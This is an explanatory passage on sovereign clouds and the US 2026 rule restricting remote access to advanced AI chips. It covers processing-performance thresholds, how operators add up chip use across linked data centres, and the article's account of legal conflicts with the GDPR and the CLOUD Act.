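Sovereign clouds are meant to address both location and control. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026, with German companies running it and EU residents as operators. This should remove most remote support from abroad, but Amazon still owns those companies, so a US court might decide that Amazon controls their data. France's SecNumCloud certificate also limits shareholders from outside the EU to 24% of a provider each and 39% together. S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls, sells Google's cloud technology under this certificate, so its customers still depend on an American company for the software.

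The US has its own ownership rule for data. The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, in force since April 2025, restricts deals that would give "covered persons" access to large sets of Americans' data, even if the data stays in the United States. Covered persons include companies that are based in a country of concern, such as China or Russia, or are at least 50% owned by such a country or by other covered persons. They also include foreigners who work for those companies or live mainly in one of those countries.

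The rule applies to health data on more than 10,000 people, so it covers a US hospital that trains a model on 50,000 American patients' records. The hospital may not sell the records to a covered person, but it can hire one as a contractor if it adopts security measures that keep the contractor from reading the data in usable form. The hospital may have to treat two support engineers with the same role on the same cluster differently because one lives in Dublin and the other in Shanghai.

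### The US rule on rented chips

In November 2026 the US applied a similar idea to computing power. Its export rules already required a licence to send advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other listed countries, or to their foreign subsidiaries. But these companies could apparently rent time on the same chips elsewhere. National Law Review (2026) reports that as sales to China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips.

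The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this route. The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, and its rule took effect on November 19. The main test is roughly this:

*A party needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer covered chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate processing performance.*

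A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule covers data centres anywhere outside the United States, including those of American companies. It does not cover chips in US data centres, because those chips have not been exported.

The unit measures a chip's speed, adjusted for the size of the numbers it works on. National Law Review puts Nvidia's H100 at 15,832 units, so 758 of them exceed the limit. The newer B300 has about 54,000 units, so 223 exceed it. The AI Diffusion Rule, a broader framework from January 2025, would have let each customer receive 26,900,000 units a year without a licence, more than twice the limit. The government never enforced that rule and has now repealed it.

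The limit applies to speed, so it doesn't directly cap the total computation a customer can do. On a plain reading, a customer needs a licence to rent 800 H100s for one day but not to rent 700 for a year. A company that kept 757 H100s busy for a year at 40% of their peak speed could perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations at 16-bit precision, just below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. The limit therefore allows substantial training runs, but probably not the largest ones.

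The restriction also covers indirect access. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, it applies if a customer from an unrestricted country trains, helps to train or supplies models for a restricted company. A German laboratory that rents a large cluster and sells model access to a Chinese company could therefore bring its data centre under the rule.

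### Customer checks, deadlines and the exemption

Chip sellers must find out how their data centre customers screen their own customers, including whether the screening looks for direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the restricted countries. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that these checks are partly meant to catch restructurings and spin-offs designed to hide an owner.

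A seller can't avoid the rule by not asking. "Knowledge" includes awareness that a forbidden use is highly probable, and if a data centre won't or can't provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the seller knows. The seller has to resolve the doubt before shipping.

Operators have duties after delivery too. If a foreign data centre starts giving a restricted company more than the permitted amount, the bureau treats the change as a "transfer (in-country)", even though the chips haven't moved. The operator needs a licence for this, whether or not it took part in the original purchase. Sellers who ship without a licence must warn buyers of this requirement in writing.

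Data centres that already gave restricted companies a "significant volume" of computing power have 90 days to get a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that operators must have the licence by February 17, 2027, and that a pending application isn't enough. The rule doesn't define "significant volume", but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that it probably means more than the same 12,000,000 units. The bureau will consider each of these applications on its merits, but its presumption for most direct sales of advanced chips to restricted companies is refusal.

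The main exemption covers commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for online shops and social media. The chips must do nothing else for that customer, and the supplier has to file a report. A system that also writes text or makes images doesn't qualify. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule's text conflicts with its introduction, because the text exempts these systems but the introduction describes existing operators as having 90 days before they too need a licence.

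### Two sites with 400 chips each

A company runs data centres in Frankfurt and Madrid and rents 400 H100s in each to the same customer, a Singapore company with a parent in Beijing. At about 16,000 units a chip,

*Frankfurt: 400 × 16,000 = 6,400,000*

*Madrid: 400 × 16,000 = 6,400,000*

*Together: 12,800,000.*

Each site is well under the limit, but together they are 800,000 units over it. Their totals are added together if the data centres are "linked". Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers data centres that connect their equipment to "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". A digital link is enough. A company that moves jobs between Frankfurt and Madrid whenever one is full would probably meet this definition.

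Neither site's own permission system would notice a problem. In Frankfurt the customer is an ordinary tenant with a namespace, a few roles and a quota of 400 chips, and the same is true in Madrid. The operator needs at least these facts to see that the combined rental requires a licence:

| What the operator must know | Why it matters | Where it might come from |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of the tenant and its ultimate parent | Determines whether the tenant is restricted | Company registers and ownership checks |
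| Whom the tenant works for | Training or supplying models for a restricted company also counts | Contracts and questions to the tenant |
| Type and number of chips it can use at each site | Gives the processing performance | The system that allocates chips |
| Which sites work as one | Determines which totals to add | Network and scheduling records |
| What the tenant does with the chips | Decides whether the exemption applies | The tenant's statement and the filed report |
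| Licences already granted | May allow a larger total | The legal department |

Roles could record these facts only clumsily, because most of them describe the tenant's company or the operator's network and have nothing to do with anyone's job. They fit an attribute-based rule much better:

*Give tenant p another c chips at site s if and only if p isn't restricted, or restricted tenants' total across all sites linked to s, including the new chips, is at most 12,000,000, or a licence or the exemption covers the allocation.*

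For simplicity, the total leaves out chips that a licence or the exemption already covers. The check belongs in the system that allocates chips rather than at login, when nobody has yet said how many chips they want.

The two sites also can't decide separately, because both might approve 400 chips at the same moment and together exceed the limit. As with a quota of GPU-hours shared between regions, the operator needs either one central count or a limit divided between the sites in advance, which here would be 375 chips each.

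Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find that the rule doesn't clearly settle whether to add separate customers' chips together. Suppose one Chinese company rents 400 chips in Frankfurt and an unrelated one rents 400 in Madrid. Katten advise tracking the total for each customer group, which would put both companies under the limit. The formula above adds up all restricted tenants' chips, which is safer but will sometimes block business that the rule permits.

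Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) raises the further option of separating the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest. Limiting those customers to one site outside the pool would make the total easier to track. But the operator would lose some of the flexibility that made linking the sites worthwhile, and a tenant that spreads one training run over two supposedly separate sites might link them again.

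A tenant's ownership can also change while everything in the cluster stays the same. If a Chinese group buys a Spanish start-up that rents 800 H100s, the start-up's staff, logins, roles and data may stay the same, but its computing power now counts towards the limit. Short-lived credentials don't help, because the system will renew them for the same tenant. The operator needs a contract that requires tenants to report changes of ownership, and regular checks in case they don't.

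### Whether the agency may regulate a service

The main legal objection is that renting out computing power is a service, and the bureau had advised in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that such services were outside its rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's reasoning that a provider of computing capacity isn't "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A customer who rents an H100 in Frankfurt receives only the results of the chip's calculations.

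Critics can also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill the bureau had argued for, which would give the government explicit power over remote access. Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it hasn't become law. WilmerHale thinks this leaves it unclear whether the bureau has the authority for every part of the rule.

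The bureau calls the rule a "logical extension of existing controls". Formally, the rule requires a licence to export or transfer chips, and the rental only determines when a licence is needed. Export rules have long depended on what the buyer will do with the goods. The bureau also relies on a 2023 control on exporting chips "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. In an explanation quoted by Holland & Knight, the bureau says this phrase was never limited to shipments that such a company receives. In its view, the phrase also covers chips in a data centre where a restricted company is the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. The bureau advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

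Many companies probably learned of this reading from the new rule. National Law Review mocks the idea that a ban had existed since 2023 without anyone noticing, and Morrison Foerster says the bureau's claims about earlier deployments are open to dispute.

The bureau's argument is strongest for chips that a seller hasn't shipped, because a condition on their future use is ordinary export control. It is weaker for chips already installed, because to call a new rental contract a "transfer", the bureau has to treat the chip as changing hands while the same operator keeps it in the same rack. The bureau's support for the bill suggests some doubt about its powers but doesn't prove it lacked them, since an agency may want Congress to confirm a power it already claims. Operators can't wait for a court to decide, because the rule already applies while the bureau collects comments.

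### Where the regimes conflict

The same US rule also has a location test, which now requires a licence to send covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them, because the bureau thinks smugglers are more likely to divert them there. Buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if the seller files monthly reports. A French cloud company that wants H100s for a data centre in Singapore therefore needs a licence, while an American competitor doesn't. If the two competed for a French government contract under SecNumCloud, ownership would favour the French company instead. Each government treats ownership as a safeguard when the owner is under its own jurisdiction.

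Customer checks can conflict with privacy. An operator has to know whether a tenant is training a model for a restricted company, but confidential computing is designed to stop the operator from seeing what a tenant does. The operator could ask for attestation of the software, but a report that identifies a training program doesn't show who will get the finished model. The operator has to rely on contracts and the tenant's word for that information. The ownership records may also name individual shareholders. If a German operator sends those names to an American chip seller, that is a transfer of personal data under the GDPR. The operator should send a description of its checks and their results, and leave out personal details the seller doesn't need.

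The GDPR does not cover truly anonymous data, but the Justice Department's rule applies to bulk data on Americans even if it has been anonymised or encrypted. A dataset that a European subsidiary may share freely could therefore be restricted for its American parent.

Export policy on model weights adds another inconsistency. The November rule repealed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on exporting the weights of advanced closed models. A developer might therefore need no licence under that control to send its weights to a Chinese company, while the data centre might need a licence to serve the same company answers from a large foreign cluster. A provider that checks ownership only when it allocates chips would miss the copying of weights, which is harder to reverse than a chip allocation.

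Data residency and the chip limit are easier to reconcile. A provider that keeps German data on a self-contained German site has less reason to share work with other sites, so it may not have to add up chip use across them. But if it does link the sites, each one has to share records of its tenants' owners and chip use with the others, and a strict sovereign cloud may not allow those records to leave the country.

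When several laws restrict access, an operator can comply with all of them by granting only the requests that every applicable law permits, though this will block some legitimate work. Complying with every law may be impossible when one requires access that another forbids. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to hand over personal data isn't enforceable in the EU unless it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. A US provider that receives a CLOUD Act order for data in Frankfurt may find no agreement or other legal ground that allows the transfer, and would then have to break one of the two laws. Its customers can reduce this risk by encrypting their files and keeping the keys, but this protects an archive better than a working AI service, which has to decrypt each prompt to answer it.
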